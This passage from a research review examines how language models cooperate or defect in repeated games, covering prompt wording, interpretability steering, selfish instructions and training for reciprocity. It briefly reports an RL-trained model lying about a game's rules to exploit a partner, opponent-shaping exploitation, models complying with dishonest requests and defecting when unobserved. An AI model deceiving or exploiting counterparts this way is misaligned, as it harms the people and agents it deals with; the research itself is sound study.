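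The layout of the instructions mattered far more than the moral language. Each model received a short description of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when this description was written as two sentences, 23% when nearly the same content was a bulleted list, and about 97% when it was a table. The list lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 78 percentage points.

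Because one choice in ten was a last-round choice, the 98% figure means that GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than 80% of last rounds, even if every defection came in round 10. De Melo and colleagues found that the same model defected in all 90 of the last rounds they examined, where the options were "green" and "blue". The labels could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different partners, payoffs and instructions. GPT-5.2's cooperation varied even within the study by Ye and colleagues. Moral language raised it by 19 points, so the model cooperated at most 81% of the time with the ordinary labels, although those runs used the same two-sentence description.

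The order of the options can also affect cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open models in ten-round games. Reversing the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos always listed "Cooperate" first. If order alone were responsible for the cooperation they saw, the label "Circle" should have produced the same amount, but the words and their order could have had a combined effect.

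Familiar patterns can also produce defection. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating scored higher than defecting in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. It seems to have followed a memorised rule about how such games end instead of comparing the payoffs.

#### Models that cooperate under neutral labels

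The words in the prompt can't explain why the leading Claude models cooperate in the last round, since Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters. Some models tested by Pal and colleagues and by de Melo and colleagues also cooperated to the end under neutral labels. These models must have identified the cooperative option from the payoffs.

A model that can write before it chooses may translate neutral labels back into familiar terms such as "cooperate", and then follow whatever habit those terms trigger. In an example that Affonso prints, Claude Opus 4.6 writes "I'll cooperate" before choosing Option J. The models that answered Lekeas and Stamatopoulos with one word could not write anything first. Asking the Claude models for an immediate answer, with neutral letters and an announced last round, would show whether their cooperation depends on this translation.

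### Reading an answer at each layer

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called activations. The model then converts the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

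Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to 50 prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. They counted only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to sum to 1. In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" had the higher probability in layers 0 to 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at layer 31, the last layer.

| Model | Highest probability of "Cooperate" in the late layers | Final probability |
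|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The late rise is about the same size in all three models, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the final drop determines how a model plays. They say that the final probabilities put the models in the same order as their cooperation with step-by-step reasoning, but this treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 from equilibrium as full cooperation. On their scale, 0.00 means constant defection, so Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating but cooperated least after reasoning.

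Single-word answers match the readouts better. The readouts for the two larger models in the table ended above 0.5 and both models always cooperated, while the readout for Llama-3-8B ended below 0.5 and it almost always defected. This is perhaps the fairer comparison, because the readout comes before the model writes any reasoning.

Renaming the options also had an effect inside Llama-3-8B, where the late rise disappeared with "Circle" and "Square". It was also absent in all six of the random games that the researchers examined this way. With the original words, the rise remained when they removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, so it seems to depend on those words.

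Removing the game's name raised Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate from 2% to 100% when the researchers always used the model's most likely answer, but the layer-by-layer readout barely changed. If the same internal pattern can accompany both near-constant defection and constant cooperation, something else must determine which one the model chooses.

The readout may also not measure a choice. It compares the words for the two actions, but the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Llama-3-8B's most likely continuation began with a request to respond, not with either action. The researchers also left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message, although they had used it when the models played the game.

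### Steering and clamping

A correlation between activations and choices doesn't show which causes which, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the activations directly. They took the average difference between Llama-3-8B's activations on contrasting prompts to get a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the activations.

Steering adds a multiple of this pattern to the model's activations while it processes the prompt. The researchers added it at three layers and at every position in the text. Moderate steering in one direction raised the probability of "Defect" from 0.61 to 0.995, and stronger steering in the opposite direction raised the probability of "Cooperate" to 0.97. Strong steering also made the model's writing incoherent and eventually reduced it to repetition.

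Clamping is more precise. The researchers measured how much of the pattern was present at one layer, only at the last position in the text, and replaced that amount with a fixed value. As they raised the value in twenty steps, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.00 to 0.925, and the writing stayed fluent. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the increase.

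This shows that the direction can control the readout. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to decide, much less that the direction represents concern for a partner. One reason for doubt is that in the stag hunt the same direction pushed the model towards hunting hare alone, when a general tendency to cooperate should have pushed it towards stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this result as evidence that the direction represents more than the word "Defect", and they may be right.

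When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got directions that were almost identical to each other but unrelated to the original. Clamping along the new directions never raised the probability of "Cooperate" above about 0.51.

They also clamped along three random directions and describe the effects as erratic, but some were very large. Moving from the lowest value to the highest along one random direction changed the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.86 to 0.04, nearly as wide a range as the original direction produced. The order is reversed, but this doesn't matter because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The original direction's steady response at all twenty values is still notable, but they don't report whether this random direction's response was as steady, so their claim to have found a uniquely important direction is weak.

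The researchers ran all these interventions on Llama-3-8B, which almost always defected in the standard game. They did not run them on any of the three models whose constant cooperation they set out to explain.

### The base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B. The late rise in the probability of "Cooperate" began earlier and was stronger there than in the instruction-tuned version, which suggests that instruction tuning did not create the tendency to cooperate. In the base model, the probability passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and did not fall at the end, so instruction tuning seems to have added the final drop.

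This finding supports pretraining as the source, as the imitation explanation predicts. It also matches Liu and colleagues' results for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, but a bias towards the first option listed might explain both findings.

The base-model test used an older set of randomly generated prompts. On such prompts, the instruction-tuned model's readout had peaked near 0.80 instead of 0.95, so the choice of prompts can shift these figures considerably. The contrast at the last layer is large enough that it would probably remain if the test were repeated with the new prompts. But it comes from one small model, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not examine the base versions of the three models that always cooperated. Post-training could have strengthened the tendency in those models, even though it restrained the tendency in this one.

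### Steering altruism

The experiments so far looked for what makes a model choose one of two words. Other researchers have looked for something closer to a general tendency, by testing whether a single change inside a model makes it more generous in several different games.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, began with the dictator game in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave away 49% of its money on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when an otherwise identical prompt described it as selfish. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected the features that differed most between the two prompts.

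Swapping the values of these features between the prompts moved the model's giving in the expected direction. Most of the effect came from features that were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Swapping only those features lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for features associated with quicker judgements. This model's generosity therefore doesn't seem to be a reflex that careful reasoning would remove.

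The researchers next combined the features into one direction and applied it in other games, using prompts that didn't mention generosity or selfishness. In a trust game, where an investor sends money in the hope that the partner will return some, the model normally sent 16% of its money. Steering raised this to 43% or lowered it to 3%, depending on the sign. Contributions to a public good also moved in the expected direction. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the steering wasn't just making all the model's numbers larger.

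The effect carries over to games with different rules and vocabulary, so it is better evidence for a general disposition than anything in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' experiments. The disposition looks more like fairness than pure altruism. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Steering the model towards generosity made it demand a larger share before accepting, whereas a responder who cared about the proposer's money would have accepted a smaller one. A concern for fair shares could also lead a model to cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating with defectors, as the leading Claude models do.

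In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found a direction for altruism without using games. They had Qwen2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping co-workers, once with altruistic instructions and once with selfish ones, and took the average difference in its activations. Adding that difference to the model's activations raised its giving in a dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100 and made it cooperate more often in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. A single round is also a last round, so an internal change linked to altruism can produce last-round cooperation.

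Steering in the selfish direction had much weaker effects, and strong selfish steering even increased some offers, so it is uncertain whether the altruistic direction has much influence on the model's ordinary choices. If it did, removing it should have made the model clearly more selfish, unless the model was already about as selfish as its instructions could make it. The ratings give some support to that possibility, because responses without any instruction were about as unaltruistic as those with selfish instructions.

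A direction can also change a model's words without changing its choices to match. Sun and Zhang built another direction, for forgiveness, and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed the model. Steering towards forgiveness made the model write more about second chances and rebuilding trust, but the model sent less money. A model's talk of fairness in the last round is therefore weak evidence that it cooperates because of fairness.

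Steering a model to make a different choice doesn't reveal its motive. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) steered Gemma and Llama 3 models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the options "green" and "blue". Amplifying features for those colour words changed how often the models defected, as did amplifying features for more abstract concepts. Steering can make a model cooperate by making it more likely to write a particular word, so it is useful to test steering in games that use different words for the options.

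## Selfish instructions, higher stakes and partners who defect

A model that cooperates in a neutral test may stop when a user tells it to pursue its own interests, when more is at stake, or when its partner defects. Earlier evidence on instructions is mixed. In Guo's study, GPT-4 almost always cooperated when given a fair role and seldom when given a selfish one. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o still cooperated when the prompt described a self-interested player.

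### Telling a model that only its own payoff matters

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) changed the stated goal in a ten-round group game. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units, and in every round each copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Players keep what they don't contribute, but if the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a known probability. An equal share of the 120 units is 20 per player, or 2 per round.

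When that probability is zero, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, because there is nothing to prevent and the pool pays nothing out. Four of the five models still contributed, although neither self-interest nor concern for others is a reason to do so. The table shows the average contribution per player with no risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
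|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a climate account and said the group "must" reach the target, so a model could have taken the target as an order. Removing this language made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing when the prompt added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. With the same statement and a 10% risk, they still contributed about 20 units, so they weren't simply treating "own payoff" as an instruction to give nothing.

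At a 10% risk, that is a poor choice for a player who wants the highest average payoff. If everyone contributes an equal share, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each has a 90% chance of keeping 40 units, for an average of 36. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted strongly to the risk once it had the selfish goal, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. A player extremely afraid of losing everything might contribute at both risk levels. But under the original prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually say in a separate conversation which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk while their contributions did not.

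Qwen3-235B made the opposite mistake in the last round. It typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Suppose its five partners have done the same for nine rounds and will pay 2 again in the tenth. The pool holds 108 units and their last payments will bring it to 118, which is 2 short of the target. A player with 22 units left can pay 2 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and risk losing all 22. Even a selfish player does better by paying if the risk is above 1 in 11. When Qwen3-235B played with five scripted partners who always paid 2, the group missed the target by that one payment in almost every game. Its last-round defection looks like a habit, as did Qwen3-32B's in Bin Tareaf's experiment.

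Affonso planned to vary the goals and personalities in the prompts but did not do so at scale, so it is unknown whether Claude Opus 4.6 would still cooperate in round 10, the last round, if told that only its own points count. One reason to think it might not is an experiment Affonso cites, in which language models complied with requests to act dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people.

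### Selfish roles and larger numbers

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested roles and stakes together in 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas, each announced as ten rounds long. Copies of a model played each other, and one line of the prompt told each copy that it was cooperative or selfish. The payoffs were penalties in a criminal interrogation. Two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 6 each, and a lone defector got 0 while the partner got 10. To vary the stakes, the researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

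Multiplying every penalty by the same factor should not change the choice of a selfish player, or of a player who gives the partner's penalty a constant weight. Cooperating with a cooperator adds 2 to the player's own penalty and saves the partner 8, so a weight above 1/4 is enough for the second player to cooperate, whether the numbers are 2 and 8 or 2,000 and 8,000. A player with a fixed dislike of betrayal should cooperate less as the penalties grow. If avoiding betrayal is worth 3 units to that player, it will accept an extra penalty of 2 but not one of 20.

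An earlier version of the paper reported the reverse. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the share of players who resembled constant defectors fell from about 39% to 18% as the penalties rose from a tenth to ten times their usual size. The researchers suggested that models defect less when defection hurts the partner more. But the player's own gain from defecting grows in the same proportion, so harm to the partner can't be the whole explanation.

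The final version used five newer models and no longer supports a general rise. Cooperation still changed substantially with the size of the numbers, but often in opposite directions in different models, so the average describes none of them well.

When no penalty in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more in the "selfish" role than in the "cooperative" one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the opposite when the penalties were larger. The interrogation story may have contributed to the first pattern, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. But the story was the same at every penalty size, so it can't explain the reversal.

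Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the models to maximise a reward, and this contradiction could explain any difference in cooperation in those languages.

The same role can also lead to different results in different models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a study by Willis and colleagues in which aggressive agents did better with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

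### Competing businesses

Business simulations put models under commercial pressure without presenting the task as a game. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyses 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, in which models, usually four, run rival vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each model is told to run its business profitably, and the instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or collusion. Models can see each other's prices, exchange emails, and transfer money or products. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), models from four companies set prices for competing products, each with the goal of maximising its firm's long-run profit.

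These settings are more realistic than a payoff table, but they don't test final-round cooperation directly. Sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high gain at their customers' expense, so their cooperation needn't come from goodwill. Sellers in the pricing game are also told that the number of rounds is unknown, which gives selfish sellers a reason to keep prices high. A more direct test would be to announce the last day of a vending simulation and check whether a model still pays its debt to a rival.

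Bargaining games give mixed evidence on whether cooperative models demand less when they negotiate. Affonso concludes that a model's cooperation rate is a poor predictor of how much it demands when two players divide a sum. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the sum, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. The conclusion is based on matches between models, which did not include the four Claude models with cooperation rates near 70%.

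### What a defector can gain in ten rounds

A player's exploitability is how much a partner can gain at its expense by choosing the best strategy against it. The next table shows the player's total after ten rounds with the usual payoffs, followed by the partner's.

| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat, then defects in round 10 | Partner always defects | Partner plays the best strategy against the player |
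|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27, 32 | 0, 50 | 0, 50 |
| Tit-for-tat for all ten rounds | 27, 32 | 9, 14 | 27, 32 |
| Tit-for-tat, then defect in round 10 | 28, 28 | 9, 14 | 25, 30 |
| Always defect | 14, 9 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

When only the partner defects in round 10, the player finishes five points behind, although defecting too would have earned it only one more point. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then matches its partner, so it finishes with 9 points instead of the 10 it would have earned by always defecting. An unconditional cooperator gets nothing against the same partner, which gets 50 points.

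A player who plans to defect in round 10 can still be exploited. A partner who expects that defection can defect in round 9 and finish with 30 points to the player's 25, which is the first step of unravelling. A player who always defects cannot be exploited, but two such players finish with only 10 points each.

#### Changing partners often

The last-round loss is small, but it happens again with every new partner. Suppose a player has 100 rounds to play, and each partner cooperates until the last round of their match and then defects.

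| Rounds with each partner | Player cooperates in last rounds | Partners' total against that player | Player also defects in last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 320 | 280 |
| 5 | 240 | 340 | 260 |
| 2 | 150 | 400 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 100 |

When each partner stays for only one round, a player that starts by cooperating never gets to retaliate, so it does as badly as one that always cooperates.

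Information about a new partner's past behaviour can reduce this loss. Jung and colleagues also tested their five small models in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, where the prompt gave the partner's public score and a short record of its earlier choices. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. For the two instruction-tuned models, Llama and Gemma, the difference was 37 points.

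Models can also exploit a partner's good reputation. When told that nobody would see their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the top reputation score of 5 than against those with a score of 4.

### Cooperating last and tolerating defection

The next table gives Affonso's percentages for how often models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after it defected, again pooled over several cooperation games.

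| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is close to tit-for-tat. If it cooperates in round 1 and then 4.5% of the time, it will average about 8.6 points against a constant defector's 15.6. Gemini 3 Flash would average 9.0 to the defector's 14.1 if it also cooperates in round 1. An unconditional cooperator would get 0 to the defector's 50. Llama 3.3 70B is easier to exploit than the other two models because its partner can make it more cooperative by defecting. If it cooperated 22.2% of the time in every round, it would get about 8 points to a constant defector's 19.

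Affonso treats the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and argues that the Claude models' greater forgiveness prevents one defection from causing permanent conflict. The difference matters little in a ten-round match, because a model with a 4.5% chance per round of offering cooperation again would take about 22 rounds on average to do so.

Willingness to cooperate in the last round and tolerance of defection are separate traits. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none, yet both rarely cooperated after a defection. Cooperating in the last round loses a player one or two points per partner, while tolerating defection can lose it a point in every round and gives the partner a reason to keep defecting.

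Affonso writes that only cooperation pursued for its own sake is robust to exploitation at the end of a game. That is true for the partner, who can safely cooperate with such a model in round 10, but the partner can exploit the model.

Some newer models tolerate much more defection than others in the group game with a shared pool. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted partners who never contributed. Qwen3-235B contributed 29.9 units on average and Grok 4.20 contributed 30.7, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 13.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed more than a third of their total after the target was out of reach, when no belief about their partners could justify it. The prompt didn't show the pool's total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these contributions.

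Other models took advantage of Grok 4.20. In a group with five copies of it, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Grok 4.20 contributed more than the other model in every two-model group it joined, and in all such groups the model that contributed more earned less on average.

### One defector among cooperators

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four models with each other for 50 rounds, using the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the models answered with a single word, any two of the three larger models cooperated in every round, just as they had with their own copies. When one of the larger models faced Llama-3-8B, which almost always defected, play settled into mutual defection. The reported distances from equilibrium imply that the larger model cooperated in no more than about three of the 50 rounds on average.

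The larger models therefore kept cooperating only with partners who also cooperated, so defectors could not exploit them for long. If the word "Cooperate" triggers a habit in these models, the habit must include retaliating against defection.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the defection contagious, but every game had only two players. The results show that the larger models retaliate, but not whether they would then defect against a third player who had done nothing wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made both the steady cooperation and the collapse weaker and more variable.

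A single defector can do more damage in a group that pays only what it needs to reach its target. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached their target by paying their exact shares. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually skipped the last payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target without that payment because they had paid more than their share.

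Jung and colleagues tested the opposite case by instructing two of the five copies in a group to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. In the reasoning models, the three ordinary copies cooperated more often over the whole match and started defecting later. In the instruction-tuned models, the effect was weak or inconsistent.

A player who returns cooperation will cooperate more when it meets more cooperators, so this result needn't mean that the reasoning models became more generous. It does suggest that they weren't looking for partners to exploit, because constant defection would have earned them the most against a partner who never retaliated. The growing record of earlier play may also have affected cooperation.

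### Partners that exploit

Models have generally done well against fixed strategies. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them. They started by cooperating, retaliated when provoked and were generous. When a partner changed strategy during a game, they responded within a few rounds. It is unclear whether they adapt as well as people do, since the paper's abstract rates them as equal or better and its introduction rates them as worse.

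Jung and colleagues had each model play 30-round games against extortionate and generous strategies. An extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while taking most of the gains for itself. A generous strategy accepts the smaller share.

On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, but the difference ranged from 2 points for OLMo 3 7B to 53 for Qwen3 8B. The instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

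Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' behaviour "passive compliance". The term may overstate how similar the two models are, since Gemma 3 12B became somewhat less cooperative after being exploited. Compliance isn't necessarily a mistake, because over a long game a player earns the most against an extortionate strategy by always cooperating, even though the partner gains more. Refusing to cooperate punishes the partner's unfairness but lowers the player's own payoff, as rejecting a low offer does in the ultimatum game.

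The reasoning models sometimes defected because they considered only one round. In one example, Qwen3 8B assumed its partner would cooperate with probability *p*, calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* points and defecting 4*p* + 1, and chose to defect. The calculation is correct for a last round, but in earlier rounds it leaves out how the partner will respond. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score, the gap between Qwen3 8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder is only about the model's own total score, so it gives no reason to cooperate in the last round.

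#### Adversaries that learn

An opponent with a fixed strategy may miss a weakness that a learning opponent would find. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, against fixed opponents in a bargaining game. Each round, two players divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values the coins at 10 points each and who values them at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game scales them down. Both players earn the most over time if they tell the truth and let the one who values the coins more take them all.

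The fixed opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit it. For example, the small model sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and took fewer coins. The same method worked against GPT-5 Nano at low effort, but the researchers ran that test only once.

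GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, but defecting reliably in those games evidently does not protect a model from a partner who lies about the rules. In both cases the weakness may have been gullibility more than generosity, and more reasoning might have corrected it.

An adversary can also exploit a player that is still learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of Gemma 2 2B repeatedly played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma and updated after each game. When both learned in the ordinary way, they ended up always defecting and earned 1 point per round. The researchers then trained one copy to maximise its total score over several games, so that it could learn how its own play changed the other copy.

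This copy first cut its cooperation sharply, then kept it high enough to make the other copy continue cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. It ended with 3.96 points per round, while the other copy got 0.10, less than it would have got from mutual defection. The same method made the other copy cooperative when the researchers gave the first copy a higher reward for mutual cooperation. They tested only one small model. An assistant whose training has finished would not learn this way during a game, but it could be vulnerable if its developer later trained it on records of its dealings with other agents.

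### Training for robust cooperation

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models to maximise their own rewards against copies of themselves, in the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. All the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated to some extent at first.

The researchers then used Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training strengthens an action according to *A*, a measure of how much better the player's later rewards were than usual. Advantage Alignment replaces *A* with *A* + *βBH*, where *B* is the same measure for the partner, *H* reflects how well recent play has gone for the player, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. This term strengthens actions that help the partner when recent play has gone well for the player, and actions that hurt the partner when it has gone badly. The player can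 therefore learn to reciprocate without being told to be fair.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained Qwen 2.5 7B model cooperated with copies of itself and with partners that always cooperated. Against partners that always defected, it lost the first round and then defected. The options had neutral labels, so the strategy did not depend on the word "Cooperate". A prompt asking an untrained model to reciprocate produced similar play in this game but did not work well in the other two games.

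The next table shows the average points per round in the coin game, with the first player's score listed first. For comparison, the researchers trained cooperative players to maximise the two players' combined points and greedy players to maximise only their own.

| First player | Second player | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5, 27.5 |
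| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained players lost much less to greedy partners than the cooperative players did, and got most of the gains from cooperating with each other. They also took advantage of partners who always cooperated, so the training did not give them a general concern for others' points. When the researchers trained a new adversary against them, it learned to cooperate, because it could no longer earn more by being greedy.

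The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy players, and all three runs on OLMo 3 7B with the same settings broke down into malformed output.

A player who always reciprocates can still be exploited in a last round that both sides know about. Against a player who plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds, an adversary should learn to cooperate nine times and then defect, winning 32 points to 27. Neither Piche and colleagues nor Garcia Segura and colleagues trained an adversary against a model known to cooperate in an announced last round. Doing this with Claude Opus 4.6 would show whether five points is the most a partner can outscore it by in ten rounds, or whether a learning opponent can find weaknesses that the fixed strategies did not expose.

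## Whether developers should want this disposition

Developers can train last-round cooperation into a model or out of it, as Lu and colleagues did to GPT-4o with 400 examples. They can't decide which to do from the payoff table alone, because it doesn't show who owns the points or whether the game affects anyone besides the players.

### The case for cooperating to the end

One argument for this disposition is that it raises the players' combined score. With the usual payoffs, two agents share 6 points in the last round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. If the points measure something worth having and nobody else is affected, agents that cooperate to the end leave their users better off as a group. Preventing defection in the last round might also protect earlier rounds, since unravelling starts there. But this second benefit may be small. In the games that Pal and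 colleagues ran, two copies of GPT-5 lost only 2 of a possible 30 points each by defecting at the end.

Last-round cooperation matters more when dealings are too short to build trust. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests, sharing gives each player 10 points, while keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor nothing. A first player who expects the second to keep everything won't invest, and both end up with 4. A second player known to share gets 10, so its willingness to turn down 20 points earns it 6 extra points.

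This works only if the investor knows what the second player will do. A developer could publish tests of how its model behaves on the last move, but users can change that behaviour. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt for a repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. An instruction to exploit the other agent had much the same effect on all five models they tested. A partner who can't read an agent's prompt therefore can't rely on the model's reputation. The developer could make the model resist such instructions, but users would then have less control over agents that act for them.

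Agents that cooperate even when they could safely defect might also spare their partners monitoring and disputes. But this works only if partners can tell which agents have the disposition, or if nearly all agents have it. Tewolde and colleagues object that cooperation produced by prompts or fine-tuning depends on users and developers choosing to build it in. An agent built without it would have an advantage over partners who had stopped monitoring.

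### Spending someone else's money

Most of the experiments gave the points to the model itself, but a working agent usually acts for somebody else. Suppose an agent is playing the last round for a small firm, and each point is worth $1,000 to the firm. If the other player cooperates, the agent gives up $2,000 by cooperating too. If the money belongs to the firm, and the firm wants as much as it can get and hasn't authorised any gifts, the agent should defect, even though cooperating would be generous from someone playing with their own money.

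The weakest of these premises is that the firm wants as much as it can get. Most business owners wouldn't want an agent to accept a final delivery and then refuse to pay for it, even if the supplier had no way to respond. They may worry about their reputation with other suppliers, or think it wrong. But in that example, defecting breaks an agreement the firm has made. In a bare prisoner's dilemma nobody has promised anything, so there is less reason to think the firm would want its agent to give up the money. Researchers could test whether models make this distinction by telling them the points are a client's money, then comparing how often they cooperate in the last round with and without an earlier promise to do so.

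Some models already defect when told to maximise their own score. Tewolde and colleagues gave every model this instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in single-round games. Affonso had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in about a third of last rounds, although the games and partners were different.

Obeying such an instruction too literally can also hurt the user. The one-sentence instruction from Pal and colleagues led three models to defect in a repeated game, even though steady cooperation would have earned both players more. A loyal agent has to work out what serves its user over the whole relationship, and in the earlier rounds that often means cooperating.

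A separate objection is that defectors earn more than cooperators when they meet an agent that cooperates with everyone, which may lead people to choose agents that defect. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of selection by starting with equal shares of six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that scored above average. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff in single-round games fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared.

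This is a good argument against cooperating with everyone. It applies less to the leading Claude models, which seldom tolerate defection. Selection could still work against their last-round cooperation, though, if partners change often.

### Who is outside the game

When two agents build software together and only their own users are affected, cooperating in the last round takes 2 points from one user and gives the other 3, for a net gain of 1. But if the agents are rival sellers, "cooperating" means selling less to keep the price high, so buyers pay more.

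*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro in a market of this type, called a Cournot game, in which each player chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. The paper's formula describes buyers whose purchases raise the price, but the same algebra fits two sellers with no production costs who face a price of 15 minus the total quantity.

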